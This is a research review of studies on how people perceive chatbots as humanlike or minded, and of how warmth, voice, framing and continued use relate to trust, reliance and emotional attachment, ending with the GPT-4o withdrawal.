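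The 41% rise in warmth and the 34% rise in human-likeness are relative to their starting values. The rise in warmth could therefore be a small movement on a scale from −1 to 1, and a 34% rise in human-likeness would take a share of 30%, for example, to about 40%. Human-likeness rose fairly steadily over the 12 months (a correlation of 0.80 with time), while warmth rose less regularly (0.62). Competence fell by 8%.

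These totals reflect a change in what people compared AI to. They more often compared it to a teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot or god, and less often to a computer, search engine or synthesizer (something that combines existing material into something new).

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether the metaphors were related to trust, which they measured with three survey questions. Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of AI use and time of participation together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to about 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Warmth and competence were about as strongly related to trust as frequency of use was, and human-likeness was less strongly related. People who called AI a brain or a god trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less.

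These associations don't show that a human-like image of AI makes people trust it. Participants gave their metaphor first, so someone who had just compared AI to a thief may have rated their trust lower as a result. Groups that used more human-like metaphors also didn't always trust AI more. Older people and people of colour used more human-like metaphors and trusted AI more than others. Women and non-binary people also used more human-like metaphors than men, but women trusted AI less.

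### Why the two trends differ

Timing doesn't explain the conflict, because people's metaphors became more human-like while their ratings of AI minds were falling. AIMS found that mind perception rose up to 2023 and then fell. Cheng and colleagues collected their first metaphors in May 2023, just as AIMS recorded its highest ratings, and their last in August 2024, a few months before AIMS found those ratings back at about their 2021 level. The drop in ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness happened over much the same months.

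The sample is a more plausible reason. Cheng and colleagues describe their participants as nationally representative because they matched the population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, but that may not be enough. Pauketat and colleagues used Prolific's own option for a representative sample and still found significant differences from the main AIMS sample on 82% of the questions. The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and less religious. They also had far more experience of AI, with 64% having talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main AIMS sample.

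Adjusting for these characteristics didn't help much. People on Prolific scored about five points lower on the combined measure of mind perception, even though their demographics and experience of AI would have predicted a higher score. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that researchers can't easily correct Prolific results to match the general population.

But a sample whose estimates are always five points too low can still show a trend correctly. Prolific could have produced the rise in human-like metaphors only if its members changed in a way that other Americans didn't. This is possible, because they were quicker to try chatbots and may have revised their image of AI sooner. However, Colombatto and colleagues' 2024 participants also came from Prolific, and they were less inclined to see ChatGPT as conscious than the people surveyed a year earlier. So the sample is unlikely to be the main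 reason.

The most likely explanation is that metaphors and ratings measure different things. "Assistant", "teacher" and "friend" are roles that describe what people do with a chatbot at least as much as what they think it is. Someone who started using ChatGPT to draft emails in 2023 could reasonably have switched from "computer" to "assistant" without deciding that it had feelings. The switch would still count as a move towards human-likeness on AnthroScore, because assistants are usually people.

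Some participants chose human-like metaphors for AI but doubted its capacity to feel. One compared it to a "genius friend" who can answer almost anything but "doesn't have a high emotional capacity". Another chose a robot that tries to think, "because it processes information but has no feelings". Colombatto and colleagues found the same separation between thinking and feeling when they asked people directly. Their participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for capacities such as reasoning and planning, but 12 for emotions such as fear and happiness.

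The metaphor study is therefore good evidence that Americans were talking about AI in more social terms, but weak evidence that more of them believed it had a mind. A survey could test this explanation by asking the same people to give a metaphor for the chatbot and to rate how much they think it has feelings. If the explanation is right, people who say "friend" should give only slightly higher ratings than people who say "search engine".

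The period after August 2024 is harder to judge. Sentience Institute found that people felt less socially connected to AI in 2026, which would be surprising if metaphors had kept getting warmer. But its questions about social connection cover everything from factory robots to video game characters, so people could feel more distant from AI as a whole while feeling closer to the chatbot they talk to every day.

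### Does familiarity remove the illusion?

If ratings fell while use was spreading, people may have become used to chatbots and stopped being impressed. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from an older technology, desktop computers. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated an early-1990s experiment by Nass and colleagues, who proposed the theory that computers are social actors (CASA). This time, participants did not treat a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may occur only with emerging technology.

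This would make the social response to chatbots temporary, but the experiment can't show that familiarity was the cause. It compared people from two periods about 30 years apart, not the same people before and after they got used to computers. Computers and people's expectations of them changed in many other ways over those decades. The finding is also about how people behave towards a computer, not what they believe about it. Participants in the 1990s already denied that they were being polite to the machine, so there may have been no belief in a computer's mind for familiarity to remove.

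A desktop computer also gives its users few social cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicted that people would respond socially to chatbots despite Heyselaar's result, because chatbots are still emerging and give stronger cues. Chatbots have also kept changing, so people who get used to one version soon meet another that converses better. Robots are an intermediate case, and *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards them than towards humans, even in a task adapted for robots. This finding is consistent with Heyselaar's doubts about the theory, but without an earlier measurement it can't show whether people used to be more considerate towards robots.

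Evidence about chatbots themselves points in the opposite direction. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. If familiarity removed the illusion, the most frequent users should have been the most sceptical. Colombatto concluded that conversation alone can lead people to think something has a mind. Use may well have this effect, but as with trust, a single survey can't show which came first. People who already sensed a mind in ChatGPT may have enjoyed talking to it more, and so used it more often.

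Pauketat and colleagues' comparison supports both views. Across the two samples, people who more often read or watched things about AI attributed more mind to it. Yet the Prolific sample, which had more of this exposure and more direct experience with AI, attributed less. Something the researchers didn't measure must have outweighed the exposure. It could be a better understanding of how the systems work, which is different from familiarity through daily use. The Polish survey slightly supports this, since more educated people were a little more sceptical. Its report also argues that many people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT partly because they don't know how it works.

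The AIMS trend limits how large the effect of chatbot use could be. About half of adults became users between 2021 and 2026. If becoming a user had led an additional ten in every hundred new users to say that some AI is sentient, the national figure would have risen five points, from 18% to 23%. Sentience Institute found 17%, and sampling error can't plausibly explain a six-point gap. But the survey could easily have missed an effect of two or three in every hundred, which would have raised the figure by only one or one and a half points.

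A larger effect is possible only if something else was lowering the figure, perhaps growing worry about AI or the chatbots' own replies. Caviola notes that ChatGPT explicitly denies having feelings or desires when asked. Frequent users are more likely to have seen such a denial, but also more likely to have had a conversation that felt like one with a person.

The yes-or-no question would also miss smaller changes of mind. Someone who moved from 2 to 15 on the 100-point scale after a year of daily use would probably still answer "no" or "not sure", so the AIMS figure would barely move even if millions of people did the same. Colombatto and colleagues' ratings, which would have shown such a shift, went down. But their two surveys were only 13 months apart, and the second was in summer 2024, when far fewer Americans used chatbots than do now.

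## What makes a chatbot seem like a person, and does that make people trust it?

Few people say that chatbots have feelings, but a chatbot can seem more or less human depending on how it talks and what people have heard about it. Developers control much of this, since they can make a chatbot friendlier, give it a voice or market it as a companion. The usual worry is that people will trust a more humanlike chatbot more than its answers deserve. Researchers have tested this by changing one feature at a time and measuring both how human the chatbot seems and how much people trust it.

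### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, which gave nine combinations. Each participant had two exchanges with each combination, then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including "How human-like did you perceive the chatbot?" and "To what extent do you trust this AI?" The other 57 followed the same procedure, but with varying levels of cognitive empathy (understanding what another person thinks or wants) and affective empathy (sharing what they feel).

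Warmth made the chatbot seem human, but competence did not. Earlier research had suggested that both would, because people tend to dehumanize groups they see as neither warm nor competent. The table shows how much the average ratings rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality. "No clear change" means the difference could be due to chance.

| Quality raised from lowest to highest | Human-likeness | Trust | How warm it seemed | How competent it seemed |
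|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +2.83 | +0.40 |
| Competence | no clear change | +2.31 | +0.86 | +2.97 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no clear change | +1.31 | no clear change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.80 |

Users rated a competent chatbot more than two points higher on trust, but not significantly more human. When a chatbot appeared to share their feelings, it seemed more human to them, but they didn't trust it more.

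The last two columns show what participants noticed, which wasn't always what the researchers meant to change. The instructions for cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.80 but perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31. The instructions' effect on trust may therefore have had little to do with empathy. A chatbot that understands what the user is asking for gives more useful answers, and participants did rate these versions as more useful.

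Warmth, too, may raise trust partly by making a chatbot seem more competent. When the researchers varied competence, trust rose by about 0.8 points for each point of perceived competence. Participants rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points higher on competence and 0.60 points higher on trust, so at that rate the extra competence would explain about half of the extra trust. This estimate is rough, since perceived competence may not affect trust in the same way in both cases. The instructions also listed "trustworthiness" among the traits that go with warmth, so they may have made the model sound trustworthy as well as friendly.

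Most of the gain in trust came between the minimal and medium levels. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54, while raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.06. For competence, the increases were 1.97 and 0.34. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that people distrust a cold or inept chatbot than that they greatly trust a very friendly one. Most commercial chatbots are already fairly friendly, so making them friendlier might add little trust.

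Kadambi and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to talk about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. People who discussed the two personal subjects rated the chatbot about 0.7 points more human-like than those who discussed biology or history, but they didn't trust it detectably more. This comparison is less precise than the others because it compares different people, about 30 in each group.

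In Kadambi and colleagues' statistical tests, competence had no significant effect on how human-like a chatbot seemed, and it didn't significantly change the effect of warmth (p = 0.154). These results don't support their claim that the most human-like chatbots were both capable and kind, or that friendliness without competence made a chatbot seem less human.

The participants came from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles area, and their average age was under 21. Older people, or people who turn to chatbots for company, might respond differently. Everyone saw all nine versions in one session, which could have exaggerated the differences, since an ordinary chatbot looks good right after an inept one. The researchers asked about trust but didn't test whether people relied on the chatbot. Warmth can affect reliance too. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm style made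 people agree more often with wrong answers.

### Saying "I" and speaking aloud

It makes sense to trust a competent chatbot more, because its answers are better. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested two features that don't affect the quality of an answer, the word "I" and a spoken voice. In the study, 2,165 US adults aged 18 to 90 put 20 scripted questions about medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, but for half the participants each one began "Here's what I found", and for the other half "Here's what the system found". Half of each group only read the answers, while the rest also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

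The voice made the system seem more human, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. It also led people to rate identical answers as more accurate. But overall it did not change how trustworthy they found the system or whether they would check its answers against other sources. A voice might therefore make an individual answer more convincing without changing people's general opinion of the chatbot. All the participants had used voice technology before, so novelty is unlikely to explain the results.

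A chatbot's use of "I" had no overall effect on how human-like, accurate or trustworthy people found it. But it made answers about medicines seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes the system sound like an expert when it gives detailed medical facts, but makes career information sound like an opinion.

However, this was a weak test of the word "I". The word appeared only once per answer, in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and may have stopped reading, while the voice continued through the whole answer. Everyday chatbots also say things like "I think" and "I'm sorry to hear that", which might suggest a person more strongly than "Here's what I found" does.

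*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the same two features across four generations of US adults (1,530 people). According to Google Research's summary, the voice consistently made the chatbot seem more human-like and accurate, and the researchers found no sign that its effect varied by generation. Saying "I" again had no general effect.

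In the 2024 experiment, people who rated the system as more human-like also found it more trustworthy. This is weak evidence that anthropomorphism creates trust, because competence was one of the five components of the human-likeness score. Someone who thought the answers were good would have rated the system higher on both measures without thinking of it as a person. The effect of the voice is a better test, because the researchers randomly assigned who heard it. The voice raised human-likeness and left overall trustworthiness unchanged, but the rise was so small that any resulting change in trust would have been hard to detect.

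### Companion, tool or machine

People also form ideas about chatbots from what they hear about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described their uses, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

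| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

A video of less than five minutes raised the ratings for thinking and feeling by about half a point each. Some participants may have only repeated what the video told them, but the difference in ratings of mental capacities remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned. Viewers still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

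Of the four groups, participants who watched the companion video, the message that most encouraged people to see a mind, trusted the models' answers least. They rated their trust at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video, and the other two groups fell in between. Only the difference between the companion and tool groups was clearly more than chance.

Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people and added a test of reliance. One group again watched no video. Participants answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities but had no detectable effect on reliance. All four groups gave the same answer as Theta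 74% to 77% of the time.

Only the machine video affected reliance, by making people more responsive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% for participants as a whole, but they agreed with consistent responses about as often as anyone else. If the effect holds up, explaining how chatbots work could help people notice flawed answers. It wouldn't help with errors in answers that are consistent, which are probably more common in practice.

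Using Theta also affected what people thought of language models. After the companion and tool videos, those who had already answered the questions with Theta rated the models' cognitive capacities about half a point lower than those who hadn't. Ratings of emotional capacities didn't change. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which as few as three answers from ChatGPT raised the mental capacities people attributed to it. Theta's poor answers may explain the different result, since they could have made language models seem less intelligent without affecting whether they seemed to feel anything.

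### When a chatbot claims to suffer

A chatbot could also say that it has feelings. ChatGPT normally denies having any, so Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola had it say it does. In the first version of their experiment, *Reluctance to Harm AI* (2025), 394 people on Prolific played a three-round game in which they could "harm" the AI for a small payment or refrain. The AI vividly described its pain and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and expressed gratitude and relief if they refrained. A later version, *Moral Concern for AI*, reports results from 498 Americans who played with GPT-4o.

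Caviola gave more details in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview. The payment was five cents a round, and the researchers told participants that experts couldn't rule out that the AI might suffer. Participants rated its capacity to suffer before and after the game. Most chose zero or close to zero both times, and Caviola called the increase "extremely minor". The AI's testimony evidently did very little to convince people that it could feel.

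Yet people often gave up the money rather than harm the AI, doing so in 40% of rounds in the first version and 53% in the later one. In the later version, participants became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on. Women and older people were more reluctant, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were less so. When asked why, participants usually said that the AI probably couldn't suffer but that harming it was still wrong, or that they didn't want to be the type of person who would do it.

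This resembles the politeness experiments of the 1990s, in which people treated a computer considerately but denied doing so. But participants may simply have thought it was worth five cents to avoid reading a distressing message, or wanted to look kind to the researchers. The slight rise in belief also can't be attributed to the AI's claims, because talking to the chatbot might have had the same effect without them.

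The game measured moral concern, not trust. Someone might spare a chatbot out of decency and still ignore its medical advice.

### Does seeing a mind create trust?

The idea that people trust a chatbot more when it seems like a person comes partly from research on other machines. In a 2014 experiment that Cohn and colleagues describe, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. But as Colombatto and colleagues point out, such features can affect beliefs about a machine's mind in several ways. A talking car might seem more intelligent, more capable of feeling, or both, so the experiment can't show which impression made people trust it more.

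Colombatto and colleagues therefore measured the two impressions separately. Participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was, and also rated ten capacities related to intelligence and ten related to experience, each from 1 to 100.

The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its quality. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers (63%). It contradicted those answers on 39% of the questions, or about 15 per person. The study measured advice-taking as the share of these cases in which participants switched, which averaged 58%.

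People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. Among those who saw almost no subjective experience in it, someone who rated its intelligence at 80 would switch to its advice an estimated 12 percentage points or so more often than someone who rated it at 40. The researchers call this relationship strong, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains only a small part of why some people almost always switched and others almost never did.

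By contrast, people who thought ChatGPT more capable of feeling took less of its advice, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.042 in the planned analysis). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, which would make it less useful as a source of population figures.

People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT rated it as more conscious, and so, to a lesser extent, did people who attributed more intelligence to it. Consciousness ratings had almost no correlation with advice-taking (−0.10), possibly because the opposite relationships of experience and intelligence with advice-taking largely cancelled out. In a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing hypotheses predict the data, the results were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

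Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25) and slightly more on the country questions (0.11). Without the advice task, these answers would have appeared to confirm that people trust a chatbot more when they think it is conscious.

People who reported more trust in the chatbot on the country questions also tended to take its advice more (a correlation of 0.58). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may say they trust a chatbot but act more cautiously. Alternatively, some people may choose high numbers on any scale, which would make two ratings correlate without affecting how often anyone switches answers.

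People who thought ChatGPT intelligent were more inclined to defer to its advice, but there was no sign that they benefited. When the advice contradicted a participant, it was right only about half the time, so switching didn't improve average accuracy. Taking more advice also didn't mean judging it better, since people who happened to get better advice took no more of it than people who got worse advice.

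The study also complicates the earlier finding that frequent ChatGPT users attribute more consciousness to it. When Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about different kinds of AI, they found no clear relationship between how often people used ordinary chatbots and how much consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT or how much of its advice they took. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice. They may value a chatbot for its company and still prefer their own judgment on facts about countries.

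### What the experiments add to the correlations

Colombatto and colleagues didn't manipulate participants' beliefs, so their results can't show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT makes people follow its advice. People may instead think ChatGPT is intelligent because following its advice has worked well for them. The country task probably didn't create the link, because people attributed similar intelligence to ChatGPT whether they were asked before or after it. But participants may have formed their opinions and habits long before the study.

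Some experimental evidence suggests that perceived intelligence increases trust. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read about a more intelligent AI expected to trust it more, although they also thought it more dangerous. Competence also had by far the largest effect on trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment changed the chatbot's answers, so participants may have trusted the competent chatbot because it was more useful, without forming any view about its mind.

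Whether seeing a chatbot as intelligent counts as anthropomorphism depends partly on the definition. Reasoning and planning are mental capacities, so someone who attributes them to a chatbot credits it with part of a mind. But people can call a chess program intelligent and rely on its moves without thinking of it as a person. If perceived intelligence makes people trust chatbots, that is a reason to worry about exaggerated claims of ability, which can mislead people even when a chatbot has no name, voice or personality.

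The experiments provide little evidence that people trust a chatbot more when it seems to have feelings. Affective empathy and the companion video both made chatbots seem more human, but neither raised trust. The companion video also raised ratings of cognitive capacities, which might have been expected to raise trust a little. Perhaps the increase in attributed emotion offset that effect, as Colombatto and colleagues' results would suggest. A simpler explanation is that the companion video gave people less reason than the tool video to think the chatbot's answers would be useful.

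Warmth and a voice both made the chatbot seem more human. Warmth also raised trust, and a voice made answers seem more accurate, but we don't know that the human-likeness caused either effect. People may trust a friendly chatbot more because it is pleasant to deal with and seems more competent, and some may think a spoken answer is more accurate because they find it easier to follow. In the metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues, warmth and competence predicted trust better than human-likeness did, which also suggests that people can respond to a chatbot's manner without thinking of it as a person.

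To test whether believing a chatbot has a mind makes people trust it, researchers would have to change that belief while keeping the chatbot's answers, manner and voice the same, and measure how often people followed its advice. Chen and colleagues came closest to doing this, and found that the belief made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the chatbot.

However, they used factual questions, as did Colombatto and colleagues. Believing that the chatbot can feel might matter more when someone asks for advice about a breakup or a family quarrel, where understanding emotions seems like a relevant qualification. Kadambi and colleagues did include relationship advice, but only nine people discussed it with a chatbot whose empathy varied, far too few to tell whether empathy matters more for trust there than in a conversation about biology.

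## How do one person's trust and attachment change with continued use?

National surveys can't show what happens to a person who keeps using a chatbot. Americans' distrust of chatbots' answers eased between 2024 and 2026, and their belief that AI has a mind barely changed, but either average could hide large changes in individuals. If half of users became more trusting and the other half became less trusting by the same amount, the average would not change. Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can show such changes, but if people who dislike the chatbot drop out early, those who remain will look more attached than the original group.

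### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

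The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an emotionally engaging one. Some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, others got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

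Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale after the first week. The table shows which factors were associated with higher or lower dependence at the end, after adjusting for each person's earlier score.

| | Link with emotional dependence | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.07 | Yes |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | −0.06 | Yes |
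| More time with the chatbot each day | +0.10 | No |
| More trust in the chatbot | +0.13 | No |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | +0.04 | No |

All six links are unlikely to be due to chance. Their sizes can't be compared across rows, because the rows involve different kinds of change, such as a switch from text to voice or a rise in a trust score.

Participants who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less dependent on it than those who typed. Personal topics also led to slightly less dependence, but to slightly more loneliness. Neither result fits the idea that more humanlike or intimate conversation creates attachment. The advantages of voice diminished among people who talked to ChatGPT longest each day. Among these heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with more dependence.

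Even the randomised comparison may be skewed by its adjustment for time spent. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text, so Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent equal time. But six minutes a day was typical for the engaging voice and above average for text, so the adjustment matched ordinary voice users with keener text users. That difference in keenness could explain some of the extra dependence among text users.

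Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month makes people more dependent or lonelier. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end, which could have been due to the time of year.

Fang and colleagues asked participants about trust only once, at the end of the four weeks, so we don't know whether anyone's trust rose or fell. People who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it. Trust may have increased dependence, dependence may have increased trust, or something else may have increased both, such as earlier experience with companion apps, which was also associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues reported only the perceptions that reached statistical significance, and they describe these links as hypotheses for later experiments to test. Developers therefore have some reason to expect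 that offering a voice would slightly reduce dependence among moderate users, but no good reason yet to expect the same from making users less trusting.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants gave ratings after each conversation, so the researchers could track how their feelings changed. Each participant got one of five versions of the same model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the friendliest joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. The researchers created the versions by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which is harder for a user to override than a written instruction.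 They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or UK politics.

In the first conversation, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had grown tired of the friendly versions and had also come to find the cold ones more engaging. Participants rated the friendly versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and helpfulness ratings stayed stable over the month.

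Participants' sadness when a conversation ended rose by about two points a week, and slightly faster with the friendly versions, even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. It may therefore reflect how people feel when something ends more than an attachment that had been growing all month.

Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that people don't say goodbye only out of the politeness they show to any machine.

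Kirk and colleagues compared how each participant's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed over time. Of the participants, 45% liked the chatbot more and missed it more, 18% liked it less and missed it less, 14% liked it more without missing it more, and 23% missed it more while liking it less. The researchers regard the last combination as a sign of dependency. If both trends had been pure noise, about a quarter of people would have landed in each group, so the 23% should be interpreted cautiously. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this combination.

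Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional subjects said they relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed public policy, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Differences in method may explain why Fang and colleagues found that personal topics reduced dependence. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of subject, which could include personal matters. The reliance measure used by Kirk and colleagues also covered acting on the chatbot's advice, which someone can do without feeling distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

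After a month, participants with friendly versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI in general is really conscious than those with cold ones, though most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no detectable effect. So continued use doesn't necessarily weaken the impression that AI has a mind, at least over four weeks and when the chatbot acts like a friend.

### A new companion compared with an old one

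Most participants in these experiments had not chosen the chatbot as a companion, so *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is useful because it studied people who already used companion apps. The researchers surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.ai about their own companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a new chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They gave the chatbot no name, face or personality beyond an instruction to be a companion and listen, but it could draw on earlier sessions.

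The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than the new chatbot, mostly on seven-point scales.

| Own companion's lead over the new chatbot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Agency (thinking, planning) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Experience (feeling, sensing) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
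| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Distress if access ended | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In a study by Hwang and colleagues, participants thought a new chatbot was about as intelligent as their own companion after the first chat, and were nearly as attached to it. The researchers attribute this to carry-over, since people who thought highly of their own companion also thought highly of the new chatbot. The new chatbot's scores fell on most of the 22 measures in the second week and began to recover from the third. Perhaps participants judged it by their own companion at first, were disappointed, and then came to know it in its own right. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and 26 of the 110 participants had left by the fourth week, so some of the recovery could be due to who stayed.

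Hwang and colleagues fitted a curve to each of 22 measures and report that 16 "converged" within the study. That overstates the result, because the curves close the gap between the new chatbot and participants' own companions only after the last session, and only if the trend continues. Some differences showed no sign of closing. Participants never thought the new chatbot as capable of feeling as their own companion, and losing it would have troubled them less. A new chatbot may therefore seem clever and pleasant within a month without replacing the old one.

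Companionship can also last much longer than these experiments. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, of whom 108 had stopped using the app. Users for whom the chatbot was a larger part of daily life at the first survey were more likely to have continued, and they later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Using it mainly for companionship did not predict who would continue.

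Among the 331 who continued, the mix of relationships hardly changed. The share who described the chatbot as a supportive companion rose from 40% to 42%, and the share who called it a tool, assistant or system fell from 44% to 41%. The number who mentioned companionship at all rose more, from 173 to 217. Many people evidently added a social use to a practical one.

Zhang and colleagues found that users with stronger and more lasting engagement reported lower well-being, which they attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. The links were small, and they measured time with people only in the second survey, so people whose social lives had shrunk for some other reason may have turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer again, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply, so the study may exaggerate how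 long these relationships last.

### Trust in what?

Attachment to a companion is a poor guide to how someone's trust in a chatbot's answers develops. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) used three surveys over six months to ask students and staff at a German technical institute about several kinds of trust. During that time, the share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

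| | Survey 1 (21 people) | Survey 2 (36) | Survey 3 (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is reliable (1–8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data are safe with AI (1–8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Private use is not cheating | 76% | 83% | 65% |
| Professional use is not cheating | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Use for an academic thesis is cheating | 67% | 39% | 70% |

Respondents came to see AI as more reliable but their data as less safe. By the last survey, 70% accepted the use of AI at work, while 70% considered it cheating to use it in a thesis.

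These groups are very small, and their membership changed somewhat between surveys. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, which alone could have shifted opinions about theses. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If we treat the first and last surveys as separate samples, the rise in reliability is about two standard errors and the fall in data safety about 1.7, so only the rise in reliability reaches the usual threshold for significance, and barely. The swing in opinion about theses, from 67% to 39% and back to 70%, seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered than people changing their minds twice.

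The researchers call the result "calibrated trust", but the respondents were not well calibrated. They had learned to judge reliability separately from privacy, yet still overestimated how reliable the answers were. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% got the right answer, and confidence in the solutions exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

A shorter study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), provides little evidence about how trust changes with continued use, because it measured trust in different things before and after. Sixty people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders while they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team. Their average trust in automated systems in general was 3.57 on a five-point scale beforehand, and their average trust in this particular chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. The difference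 is very unlikely to be due to chance, so people did trust the adjustable chatbot more than automation in general. But someone who distrusts automated customer service and thinks well of ChatGPT would have shown the same increase without changing their mind about anything. The session also lasted only about an hour, and no one used a chatbot with a fixed personality for comparison.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

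Users' attachment to a model may be clearest when they lose it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

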